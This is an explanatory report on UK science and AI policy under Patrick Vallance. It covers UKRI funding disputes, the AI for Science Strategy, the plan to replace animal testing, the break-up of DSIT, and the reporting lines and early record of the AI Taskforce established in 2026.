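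About 61% of the curiosity bucket is the universities' block grant, which they may spend on applied research. Vallance told the Lords that UKRI had put the grant there because "you had to put it somewhere". The £14.5 billion total is therefore a poor measure of government spending on curiosity-driven research.

AI gains most from the money for government priorities, with its annual allocation rising from £143 million to £397 million over the period. This £254 million increase roughly equals the growth in total funding for those priorities, so the other programmes together get no more cash than before. Funding for life sciences, Vallance's own field, falls from £286 million to £234 million.

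Vallance wanted Innovate UK, UKRI's business arm, to make fewer, larger awards to companies. UKRI aims to attract an average of at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money across its investments, and more when it supports companies. Vallance thought a government contract could be worth more to a young company than an early grant, because it would persuade investors that the company had a customer. He met a Treasury minister and Downing Street staff regularly to work on this.

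He also tried to make failure more acceptable. He told the Lords that if the government backed five companies and three collapsed, that should be accepted as part of innovation. He said the National Audit Office and the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee were receptive. The auditors had quarrelled with the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, so their agreement would matter to any government unit that backs unproven technology. Kendall reminded the committee that ministers would still have to defend the losses in Parliament.

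### The protests over grants

By March 2026 many scientists thought the government was cutting basic research. Several research councils had paused grant competitions, and scientists and the Royal Society had written to the Lords committee with their concerns. The committee's chair, Lord Mair, asked whether ministers were moving money from curiosity-driven work to the other two purposes. Vallance replied that this was "the exact opposite of the position".

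He said "They are not cuts" and gave a different explanation for each pause. The biology council had stopped taking applications for a few weeks while it abolished deadlines, so that scientists could apply at any time. The engineering council was opening a successful programme to other subjects. The Medical Research Council had a gap of several months between competitions, partly so that applicants could see all the money available before they applied.

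Even a short pause can hurt a laboratory that pays its junior researchers from one grant to the next. Vallance acknowledged this, recalling from his own academic career how much scientists worry about gaps in funding. He also agreed that UKRI had explained the changes badly, calling its communications "terrible".

Physicists had a more serious complaint. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) runs large research facilities and funds particle physics and astronomy. When the facilities cost more than planned, less may be left for the scientists who use them. Vallance said the council's international costs had risen by about 20% over six or seven years, while domestic spending had risen by about 11%. Other research councils had covered earlier overspends.

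The council had written to researchers asking them to work out the effects of several possible cuts. Vallance could not remember the exact figures but thought they went as high as 70%. Baroness Willis of Summertown, a scientist on the committee, had heard that a 30% cut was coming and that the council had removed the barrier between money for facilities and money for research. Vallance said that nobody had announced such a cut and that there had never been a hard barrier.

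He called the physicists' concern "very legitimate" and said UKRI must find a way to look after their research. The council's head, the physicist Michele Dougherty, would decide, with expert advice, how to divide its money, and UKRI would decide whether to bring in money from other fields. This respected the Haldane principle but did not give physicists the assurance they wanted. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, blamed energy prices and exchange rates for much of the problem and suggested that the Treasury protect the science budget from such shocks. Kendall made no specific commitment.

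UKRI's total budget and its project grants were rising, as Vallance said, but outsiders had no good way to check whether funding for individual fields was falling. UKRI had warned that nobody could directly compare the new allocations with the old ones, so a reform meant to show where money went had at first made the changes harder to see. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, promised to publish a broad comparison.

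Chapman was responsible for carrying out the reform, and Vallance credited its design partly to the geneticist Paul Nurse, whose proposals had shaped UKRI. But Vallance had set the reform's direction, and he left office with the physicists' problem unresolved. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, listed the problem among the next minister's troubles in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026).

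### The AI for Science Strategy

Vallance's main programme for AI was DSIT's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), published on 20 November 2025. He wrote the foreword with Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI. The strategy commits up to £137 million, about 7% of the £2 billion the government planned to spend on its wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030. The money is for fields where ministers thought Britain was already strong: materials, medical research, fusion energy, quantum technology and engineering biology, which redesigns living cells to make useful products.

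The ministers wanted AI to help choose experiments as well as analyse results. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. Working this way, a robotic chemist at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. DSIT planned a competition for teams that wanted to build or enlarge such laboratories.

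£137 million is a small sum in this field. DSIT noted that three companies trying to automate scientific discovery had raised almost $1 billion between them. The government could probably achieve more by supplying what companies and universities struggle to get on their own, such as shared data and time on very large computers.

The strategy's first "mission" is to be able, by 2030, to develop drugs that are ready for human trials within 100 days. Researchers must first find something in the body for a drug to act on, usually a protein, then design a molecule that binds to it and check that the molecule is unlikely to be toxic. AI systems can search the scientific literature for promising proteins, predict how tightly a molecule will bind, and estimate how the body will absorb it. DSIT put £8 million into OpenBind, a group that is measuring how large numbers of drug-like molecules bind to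 proteins, so that AI developers can train better models.

The 100 days end before the first human trial begins. Trials often take years, and many drugs fail in them, so a faster start would not bring treatments to patients equally quickly. The strategy includes plans to use AI to design trials and find suitable patients, but no comparable target for that work.

DSIT also cited Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that had offered Vallance an advisory post in 2024, as an example of British strength. It announced no funding for the company in the strategy.

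As part of the strategy, DSIT also aimed to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI and a scientific field within five years. It had already helped to fund 18 early-career researchers to study how AI is changing science, including its use in reviewing other scientists' work. Johnson said grant applications had exploded since AI arrived, which gives funders a practical reason to want the findings.

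UKRI has since taken over delivery of the £137 million, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Universities supported the general aim and called the use of AI in science "a profound opportunity" in a joint statement, DSIT's *AI for Science Strategy* (2026). DSIT had promised to choose a few more missions in 2026. The most visible result by late 2026 was a new laboratory in Cambridge that grows human tissue for testing drugs, also part of the government's plan to replace animal tests.

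### Computing power for researchers

University scientists often cannot afford the computers they need to train large AI models. The government lets them use the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. These two machines together cost £300 million. The government has committed a further £1 billion to increase public computing capacity twentyfold within about five years.

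Researchers apply for hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. One GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The last column below converts each offer in the strategy into the number of chips a team could run without stopping:

| Type of access | GPU hours | Period | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small projects | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
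| Large projects in priority fields | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | About 45 to 230 |
| "System takeover" for missions | Up to 1.4 million | 2 weeks | About 4,200 |

A small award is enough to adapt an existing model or test an idea. The largest gives one team about 80% of the system's capacity, so other users would have to wait while that team's work ran. DSIT reserved awards of this size for its missions, beginning with drug discovery, and planned to review the results of its large awards every year.

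Scientists were already using the machines when the AI for Science Strategy came out. A Cambridge team was developing MACE, a model that predicts how materials behave, and Oxford researchers had received 10,000 GPU hours for work on cancer vaccines. The government has since provided £36 million to upgrade Dawn. UKRI has set aside £750 million over four years for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, more than five times the strategy's budget.

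Vallance shared responsibility for this programme with the ministers who led on AI. DSIT's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, ran the first competition for large amounts of computing time in summer 2025.

### Scientific and health data

DSIT gave data as much attention as computing because of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. The archive held 172,816 structures by 2020, all determined by experiment and recorded in standard formats. DSIT argued that materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they lack a comparable archive.

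The strategy gives priority to creating new datasets for particular problems over tidying up old ones. By 2030, UKRI's own laboratories should store all useful data from their experiments in a form that others can find and reuse. UKRI would also run three to five pilot projects to collect data from failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish these, and an AI model trained only on successes may not learn what makes an experiment fail.

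The government planned a new data repository beside Isambard-AI and more storage in Edinburgh, because data is easier to use with the supercomputers when it is stored near them. UKRI later announced its own AI strategy, which made AI data and infrastructure one of its six priorities.

Health records are harder to share. The government and Wellcome have committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service, which would let researchers apply in one place for data held by different organisations. It resembles the National Data Trust that Vallance supported in 2024. DSIT wanted to connect health data to the supercomputers through "trusted research environments", secure systems where approved researchers can analyse records under strict controls.

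This could help with drug discovery by linking patients' scans, tissue samples and genes. It also depends on the public continuing to consent if mistakes happen. When DSIT published the strategy, it was still working out the rules and technical controls with UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data.

### Replacing animal tests

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to work towards phasing out animal testing. With a Home Office minister and an environment minister, Vallance set out how in DSIT's *Replacing animals in science* (2025), published on 11 November with £75 million in funding. They aimed to end the use of animals in all but exceptional circumstances, but gave no date.

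British law already forbids animal experiments where a suitable alternative exists, so the plan depends on producing more alternatives that regulators trust. Scientists can test drugs on organoids, which are tiny, simplified versions of organs grown from human cells. AI models can predict from earlier data whether a chemical is likely to be toxic. Neither can yet reproduce everything that happens in a whole body, and few methods have passed the checks regulators require.

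The ministers argued that a new method must give regulators enough information to judge whether a product is safe and effective, but need not copy the results of an animal test. Animals are imperfect substitutes for people, so a method based on human cells could disagree with an animal test and still be right.

The plan includes a UK Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods, due by the end of 2026, to check new methods and help regulators accept them. The government wanted to reduce the use of dogs and primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn*. Understanding Animal Research's *Government publishes alternatives strategy* (2025) includes a prediction that animals will remain necessary "for many years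 to come". The Alliance for Human Relevant Science's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) welcomed the plan as a turning point.

The plan put the science minister in charge of a group of ministers from several departments, and by February 2026 the group was meeting every quarter to track the plan's 26 commitments, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan repeated Vallance's launch statement in the Commons (Hansard, *Animal Testing in Science*) and answered MPs' questions about progress.

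Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, reviewed the first eight months in *Our analysis shows that new PM has opportunity to seize initiative* and described progress as "minimal and fragmented". The group thought the validation centre was on track but found little evidence of the promised training for regulators and young scientists. It also could not find the full £75 million in departmental budgets, though it accepted that eight months was too short for a final judgement.

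On 12 August 2026, Vallance's successor, Chris McDonald, announced £20 million for the Cambridge laboratory and £2 million for nine projects, several of them seeking alternatives to heart tests that use dogs or monkeys (UK government's *Patients to benefit from faster access to medicines*). The original plan had promised £30 million for the laboratory, and the government did not explain the difference in its announcement. In March, the medicines regulator had offered to review companies' non-animal data early, so that companies would know before a clinical trial whether the data were acceptable.

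On 27 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, the government chose NC3Rs, the national centre for reducing animal use in research, to lead the validation centre (NC3Rs, 2026). In April officials were still developing proposals for the validation centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026). The Cambridge laboratory had also opened by then.

Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures on animals in 2025, 3.8% fewer than in 2024. At that rate, the number would take about 18 years to halve. Little of the fall can be due to the plan because it appeared in November. Basic research accounts for just over half of all procedures, so replacing every safety test would still leave most animal experiments in place.

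### The Oxford-Cambridge corridor

The laboratory is on the Cambridge Biomedical Campus, near AstraZeneca, GSK and the hospital patients whose tissue it needs, and a new railway station serves the site. UKRI can pay for scientists, but research policy also involves the parts of government that deal with transport, housing, hospitals and electricity.

The government hopes to solve such problems together across the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, which Vallance has chaired since July 2026. At the other end of the corridor, Oxfordshire has the Diamond Light Source, where OpenBind works, and the Culham fusion centre, the government's first AI growth zone. Vallance's second ministerial post, in the energy department, gave him a direct interest in Culham. As chair, he continues work that already involved more than one department, but he still has to persuade the ministers who control the budgets.

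### How others judged his record

Researchers and companies were mostly sorry to see him go. The chairs of Research Plus, a group of universities, called him a "staunch and impactful advocate" for research in their *Statement on HM Government Changes* (2026). BioCentury's *Science Minister Vallance out* (2026) described his resignation, for "personal reasons", as a blow to British biotechnology. Researchers and companies benefit from research spending, so their praise is better evidence that he defended their interests than that the public got good value.

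George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, thought DSIT had concentrated on AI at the expense of other technologies. UKRI's plans partly support this view, since AI receives the largest share of the money for named industries and most of the increase. But quantum technology also gets about £1 billion over four years, and Vallance spoke in support of it in Parliament.

Johnson's criticism was more about unfinished work. The government had asked universities to concentrate on the research they did best, and Johnson expected this to be "very controversial" because some would have to give up subjects. Many universities were also short of money. Vallance had told the Lords that this was partly because overseas student numbers were falling, but he did not decide visa policy or tuition fees.

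Johnson thought Burnham's government might scale back or scrap many of Vallance's policies when it abolished DSIT. The animal testing plan, at least, continued under McDonald.

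## How the AI Taskforce was created and who answers to whom

Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026 and began reorganising the government that day. British prime ministers can create and abolish departments without passing a law first. By Friday he had announced the end of the department where Vallance was a minister, set up the AI Taskforce and made Vallance its chair.

### The week of 20 July

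The plan to abolish DSIT leaked over the weekend. That Saturday, the technology trade body techUK and Startup Coalition, which represents young companies, published an open letter calling the plan "the wrong change at the wrong time" (The Stack, 2026).

Vallance resigned on Monday. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026) quotes him as saying he was stepping down "for personal reasons" and would "continue to advise and help them in a non-ministerial capacity". That is the only explanation on record, and the abolition of his department doesn't show that he had another reason. He was out of office for four days before becoming chair if his post ended on Monday, or two days if it ended on 22 July.

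Kendall also left the government on Monday, and Downing Street confirmed that DSIT would close. Burnham promoted Kanishka Narayan, a junior DSIT minister since September 2025, to minister of state for AI and invited him to attend Cabinet. Narayan had worked in venture capital before he became an MP. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, Burnham promoted him partly to reassure technology companies. Dom Hallas, head of Startup Coalition, called the closure "clearly a bad thing" but said that if anyone in Cabinet could make up for it, Narayan could.

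On Tuesday the leader of the House of Lords, Angela Smith, announced the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), with an AI Taskforce inside it. The government's fact sheet the next day, *Machinery of Government changes*, mentions a prime ministerial adviser on AI to support the taskforce, but no chair. Vallance's role became public on Friday 24 July.

### How the government divided DSIT

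Burnham split DSIT's work between three departments. The fact sheet and the government's page on Narayan, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, together show where most of the work on AI and digital services went:

| Work | New home | Senior minister |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh |
| AI policy, AI growth zones, supercomputers for researchers, Sovereign AI, AI adoption across the economy | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Jonathan Reynolds |
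| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Lisa Nandy |

City AM reported that the decision began in the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Ben Johnson, the former DSIT adviser, told the paper "it came from the cabinet secretary", the country's most senior civil servant. He said officials at the centre of government had resented losing their digital teams to DSIT in 2024. This account relies on Johnson and unnamed sources, and neither Downing Street nor DSIT would comment.

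Peers questioned the government about the closure on Tuesday. One called it a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue". Some university leaders feared that research would become an "afterthought", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). But the head of the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, welcomed the merger of science with business, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

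Johnson predicted that staff would lose months to new teams, desks and email addresses while AI was "moving ahead at lightning speed" (Times Higher Education). He had worked for DSIT and may have been inclined to defend it, but there is independent evidence that such moves cause delay. In 2024 Starmer's government moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared online services and sets technical standards, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The Commons science committee later found that delays from that move, along with changing priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans.

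The committee thought the Cabinet Office should have kept this work, because every department depends on digital systems. It did not recommend moving the work back because it considered that unrealistic so far into the parliament (Trendall 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Burnham did move GDS, but to DCMS. Angela Hilton, a former product lead at GDS, wrote that its staff had belonged to three departments in three years and that she could see "no common ground" between GDS and its new home (The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*).

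On 22 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Reynolds which teams, budgets and liabilities his department had inherited (Beyond the Vote, *Letter to the Secretary of State*, 2026). Two weeks after DSIT closed, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to all three departments because ministers had still not confirmed where its teams would go. She saw merit in spreading science and technology across government, but warned that "vital issues" could slip down the agenda (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). The government has since published Narayan's responsibilities, which answers part of Onwurah's letter.

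### The office around the Prime Minister

The OPMC brings together Downing Street, a new Manchester office for regional growth called No.10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, runs it, and Haigh leads it politically as First Secretary of State. Haigh is also Minister for the Cabinet Office, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

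The idea came from the Institute for Government, which recommended an office of this kind in 2024. Its chief executive, Hannah White, called the decision "long overdue" and said it would leave Burnham's Downing Street better placed to deliver his priorities (Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

AI adoption is a reasonable job for an office that works for the Prime Minister because it affects every department. DSIT could encourage the health or justice department to use an AI tool, but neither had to adopt DSIT's priorities. The Prime Minister's office can bring a disagreement to him quickly.

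White's own institute also published a sharp criticism of the new arrangement. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop points out that GDS struggled to modernise departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. She also notes that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, partly because staff need new computer systems and aligned pay scales. She thinks Burnham should have given DSIT more political support instead.

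White and Dunlop could both be right. Being close to the Prime Minister helps a unit get decisions, but it helps less with replacing old computer systems or training the staff who use them. Much of the expertise for that work is in GDS, which includes the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector. The taskforce therefore leads on AI adoption while the government's main digital specialists work for another department.

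### The reporting lines

The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, sets out two separate reporting lines. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, and Narayan leads it. Haigh's office houses the taskforce, but the announcement does not include her in either line.

Formally, nobody in the taskforce works for Vallance. He can advise Burnham and argue for a decision, but Narayan and Romeo direct the staff. Kate Bingham was in a similar position at the Vaccine Taskforce, where the officials answered to the head of the business department.

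Narayan is a politician who can set priorities and defend them in Parliament, while Romeo is responsible for the officials who carry them out. In August the government named Ollie Ilott, who ranks below them both, as the director general in charge of the taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). A director general is one rank below the official who runs a department, so Ilott probably manages the taskforce's daily work.

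Ilott's appointment gave the taskforce some continuity with DSIT. He was a founding director of the AI Security Institute and became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. As director general, he was responsible for both the institute and the government's plans to benefit from AI. He had also led the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's Covid Taskforce and worked in the Prime Minister's private office.

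Narayan has less power than his title suggests. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member, and he works in two departments that other ministers run. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* notes that those ministers keep final control over spending and priorities. It also quotes Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, who thought the AI minister could become a "first mate" rather than a "captain". DSIT, by contrast, was led by a secretary of state who was a full member of Cabinet.

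Narayan's two posts give him a view of both halves of AI policy. He deals with AI strategy and public services in the Cabinet Office, and with computing, research and business in BIST. But if the departments disagree, he may be on both sides of the argument, and Haigh and Reynolds would have to settle it or take it to Burnham.

Dods also asks who controls the taskforce's budget, officials and final decisions. This matters most if Vallance and Narayan disagree, for example if Narayan wanted to introduce a tool quickly and Vallance wanted a longer trial. Narayan could instruct the taskforce to introduce it, while Vallance could ask Burnham to stop it. The government has not explained how it would resolve such a dispute, so the outcome would probably depend on whom Burnham trusted more.

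### The AI Security Institute and Jade Leung

Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved from DSIT to the OPMC. The fact sheet gives the institute's new home as the Cabinet Office, which may be consistent with this because the OPMC includes core parts of that department. The government announced the move separately from the taskforce's remit, so the institute does not appear to be part of the taskforce.

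Narayan is responsible both for promoting AI in public services and for overseeing the body most likely to find a serious danger in a frontier model. He had the same duties as a junior minister at DSIT, but the move brings the institute's findings closer to the Prime Minister. That could help in an emergency, but it could also make an unwelcome finding more awkward for a government that has staked its reputation on AI adoption.

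Jade Leung, who had linked the institute to Downing Street, gave up her main jobs two months later. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between the two roles. She reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

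On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would step back from both full-time posts at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Burnham said she would "continue this vital work in government".

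The government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course". Until it did, the taskforce lacked the full-time adviser to the prime minister included in the July plan, and Vallance's direct line to Burnham mattered more. However, he had no experience comparable to Leung's in building the institute's technical research.

### Remit, money and powers

The government describes the taskforce's "fundamental purpose" as "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". The taskforce is also meant to improve public services, help the economy grow and lead on AI adoption across the public sector.

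This remit is very wide, and other departments control much of what the taskforce would need to fulfil it. Reynolds's department is responsible for AI policy and for adoption by businesses, and Nandy's has GDS. The taskforce also does not run the hospitals, schools and councils that are part of the public sector. It can direct the strategy by deciding what the government should aim for, but other organisations will do most of the work.

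When it launched the taskforce, the government did not publish a budget or staff numbers. The AI Security Institute's planned £60 million a year is for its own work, so it is a poor guide to what the taskforce can spend. The government also announced no new legal powers. Because the taskforce is part of a department, it presumably acts through powers that ministers already have, and must follow the usual law on data protection and public contracts.

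The government gave no terms for Vallance's post either. But for a comparable post, chair of the AI Security Institute and its predecessor, DSIT published the start and end dates of Ian Hogarth's terms and a register of his interests.

### Vallance's declared interests

The latest detailed account of Vallance's interests dates from 9 July 2026, less than two weeks before he resigned. In the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *List of Ministers’ Interests* (2026), he declared investments in two venture capital trusts, funds that buy stakes in small, young companies. He also declared that a family member worked for an AI development company. The list does not name the trusts, the relative or the company.

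Vallance listed "Advisor, Isomorphic (DeepMind)" among his previous roles, which confirms that he took the post the company offered him in 2024. He also listed former roles at the Tony Blair Institute and ARIA, so he had given up all three by then. He still chaired the trustees of the foundation that awards the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

None of this shows that Vallance has acted improperly. Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser, was satisfied that ministers had resolved any conflicts or were resolving them. But that assessment covered Vallance's job as a minister for science and nuclear power. The family connection could matter more now, because the taskforce may influence which AI products the government buys. If the relative's employer sold to the public sector, Vallance might need to stay out of decisions about that employer.

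Vallance is no longer a minister, so he no longer has to declare his interests under the Ministerial Code, but he must still register them as a member of the Lords. DSIT required people it appointed to public bodies to declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that might conflict with their duties. It is unclear whether a similar rule covers the chair of the taskforce. The 2020 row over his GSK shares is a good reason to publish a new declaration early.

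### Following one decision

These reporting lines might apply, for example, if the taskforce wanted every department to use the same AI tool to sort letters from the public and draft replies.

Even before the taskforce existed, the government could press departments to adopt a tool without passing a law. In spring 2026, the Cabinet Office and Downing Street built an AI tool to search existing laws for unnecessary duties to consult or report. The attorney general, Lord Hermer, told Parliament that ministers expected all departments to use it "unless there is a justifiable reason not to" (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)).

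The table separates what the government has said from what is likely to follow:

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | The taskforce leads on public-sector AI adoption | Ilott's staff would compare products and recommend one |
| Approve the plan | The taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan | Both would need to support it |
| Win the Prime Minister's backing | Vallance reports to Burnham | Vallance could recommend the tool or warn against it |
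| Settle objections | Narayan attends Cabinet; Haigh leads the OPMC politically | Senior ministers would decide, perhaps in the AI Cabinet committee of November 2026 |
| Pay for it | The government announced no taskforce budget at launch | The Cabinet Office or each department would find the money |
| Install it | GDS and the Incubator for AI are in DCMS | They would help connect it to departments' systems |
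| Deal with refusals | Ministers allowed justified exceptions in April 2026 | The taskforce would apply a similar rule |

The plan would be most likely to stall over money. The top official in each department answers to Parliament for its spending and could object that the tool was poor value. The taskforce would then have to pay for the tool, persuade the department or ask a senior minister to intervene. The Cabinet Office is also due to lose its own top official, Cat Little, who is to move to BIST once the government finds her successor, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little appointed as new Permanent Secretary*.

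Safety checks could also be missed if no organisation is clearly responsible for them. The AI Security Institute might not test whether a letter-writing tool gave pensioners the wrong advice. GDS or the department using it would be better placed to do that, but the taskforce would need to agree this with them before staff started using the tool.

An instruction to departments would not automatically apply to the rest of the public sector. A council has its own elected leaders and budget, so the taskforce might have to offer it money or technical help instead of giving it orders.

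### Answering to Parliament

If the tool sent thousands of people incorrect letters, MPs could question Narayan about the taskforce and the relevant secretary of state about the department that used the tool. Narayan might reasonably say that the department had installed it badly, and the department might reasonably reply that the taskforce had told it to use the tool. Dunlop's request for "more clarity of responsibilities" is therefore practical as well as constitutional. Ministers could name one person to answer for a tool's results before it goes into use.

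Vallance would be harder to question than when he was a minister, because peers can no longer put questions to him. A Commons committee can invite a peer to give evidence but cannot force him to attend, though Vallance might well accept.

Even then, MPs might not learn what he had told Burnham. Governments usually keep advice to the Prime Minister private so that advisers can be frank. Vallance had pressed the government to publish SAGE's advice, but when it appointed him, it did not commit to publishing his advice on AI.

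## What the taskforce and the government have done on AI since July 2026

Little is public about what Vallance has done as chair of the AI Taskforce. He made his clearest statement in the role on the day he was appointed, and Burnham and Narayan have made most of the government's AI announcements since then. The announcements began with growth and public services in July and were mainly about safety by the end of November.

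### Vallance as chair

In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance said AI had immense potential to "transform public services, drive growth and improve people's lives", and that he intended to make sure the government delivered on it. He did not mention AI's risks. Burnham spoke of "good growth in every postcode". Only Narayan mentioned security, saying AI now had a place at the Cabinet table partly so that ministers could "secure our country".

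A few sentences of welcome are little evidence of the work that followed. Much of Vallance's advice to Burnham would be private. In 2020 he did some of his most important work in emails and meetings that the public learned about years later, through the Covid-19 Inquiry. The thin public record doesn't mean he has been inactive, but it is no reason to credit him with decisions that other people announced.

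The table lists the main acts since July and who was responsible for them:

| Date in 2026 | Act | Responsible | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Set the taskforce's remit and appointed its chair | Burnham | Growth and public services |
| September | Promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham | Safety |
| 23 September | Named Jade Leung security adviser to the taskforce | Cabinet Office | Safety |
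| 12 October | Promised new laws "wherever necessary" | Narayan | Safety |
| Autumn Budget | Provided £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Treasury | Safety and security |
| 30 November | Proposed four guardrails and created an AI Cabinet committee | Burnham | Safety |
| 2 December | Advised people to open a second bank account | Narayan | Security |

### AI in public services

There is little public evidence so far that the taskforce has increased AI adoption in the public sector, which is unsurprising after four months. Ministers have mostly described their hopes. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke of machines that would help scientists discover medicines and give care workers more time with the people they look after.

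The clearest new money for AI in public bodies is for defence against hackers. The Budget's £500 million covers "AI-powered cyber defences", the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and tests of frontier AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital that uses AI to spot intruders on its network is adopting AI, but this is probably not what Burnham meant when he talked about changing people's lives. The benefit is also harder to measure, because a hospital can time how long staff take to write letters with and without an AI tool but cannot easily count the attacks that a better defence has prevented.

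A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November made this kind of spending more urgent. The DWP pays pensions and benefits and has the largest budget of any department, about £320 billion in 2025-26. It handles so many claims and letters that it would be an obvious place to use AI on a large scale. Burnham has asked the department to arrange an expert-led review of the attack and draw lessons for the rest of government. He has also asked Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

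The taskforce reports to Romeo, so she is now responsible for encouraging departments to use AI and for checking whether their systems are secure enough. The review could delay adoption, since a department that has just found weaknesses in its network may not want to connect new tools to it. It could also help adoption if departments replace old computer systems for security reasons, because these systems are harder to use with AI and are one of the main obstacles to adopting it, as well as being easier to attack.

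### Access to other countries' AI

Some advice from outside government has addressed a different problem, Britain's dependence on AI models owned by foreign companies. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty. It warned that without urgent action the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

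The risk had become real in June, a month before the taskforce began, when President Trump announced export controls on the American company Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic had to cut off foreign users and chose to withdraw the models from everyone. British users went without them for three weeks. The AI Security Institute also lost access, although it had been one of a handful of organisations allowed to examine Mythos before its release.

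Coleman, who works in public affairs at the University of Oxford, and Lawrence, a former Treasury special adviser, draw a lesson from this episode in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. They think that mission should be to build enough "leverage" to guarantee Britain long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. By leverage they mean things the United States and its AI companies want from Britain and would lose by cutting it off. They support AI adoption in the civil service but consider it a small part of the job. They write that a taskforce that only got Whitehall to use Anthropic's Claude a little more "will have failed".

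Their main proposal is to trade "compute for access". American developers are short of sites and electricity for data centres, so Britain would offer them good terms for building in Britain if they guaranteed British users access to their best models. If Washington restricted exports again, the companies' British investments and contracts would give them reasons to lobby against the restrictions.

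Such a deal would make cutting Britain off more expensive, but not impossible. A contract with a British customer does not allow an American company to ignore an export control, and Anthropic complied with one in June even though that meant withdrawing its newest models from American customers. The deal would probably be most useful before officials decide, when companies could still persuade them to exempt Britain.

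Coleman and Lawrence also want a fallback in case persuasion fails. Britain would keep enough computing power under its own legal control to run critical public, scientific and security services without foreign frontier models. These services would switch to open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. An open model might perform less well, but nobody could withdraw it at a few hours' notice.

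This part of their plan fits most easily with the taskforce's existing job. The taskforce could ask departments to buy only AI tools that let them change the underlying model. That would cost much less than a data centre and would protect departments if a supplier raised its prices or went out of business.

Building the computing power would be harder. The government already has a target of 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity, or sixty 100-megawatt data centres. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the electricity grid takes ten months longer. Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to be able to give orders to the energy and housing ministries, and to move data centres into the faster planning system for nationally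 significant projects. They accept that the taskforce cannot lower the high price of industrial electricity.

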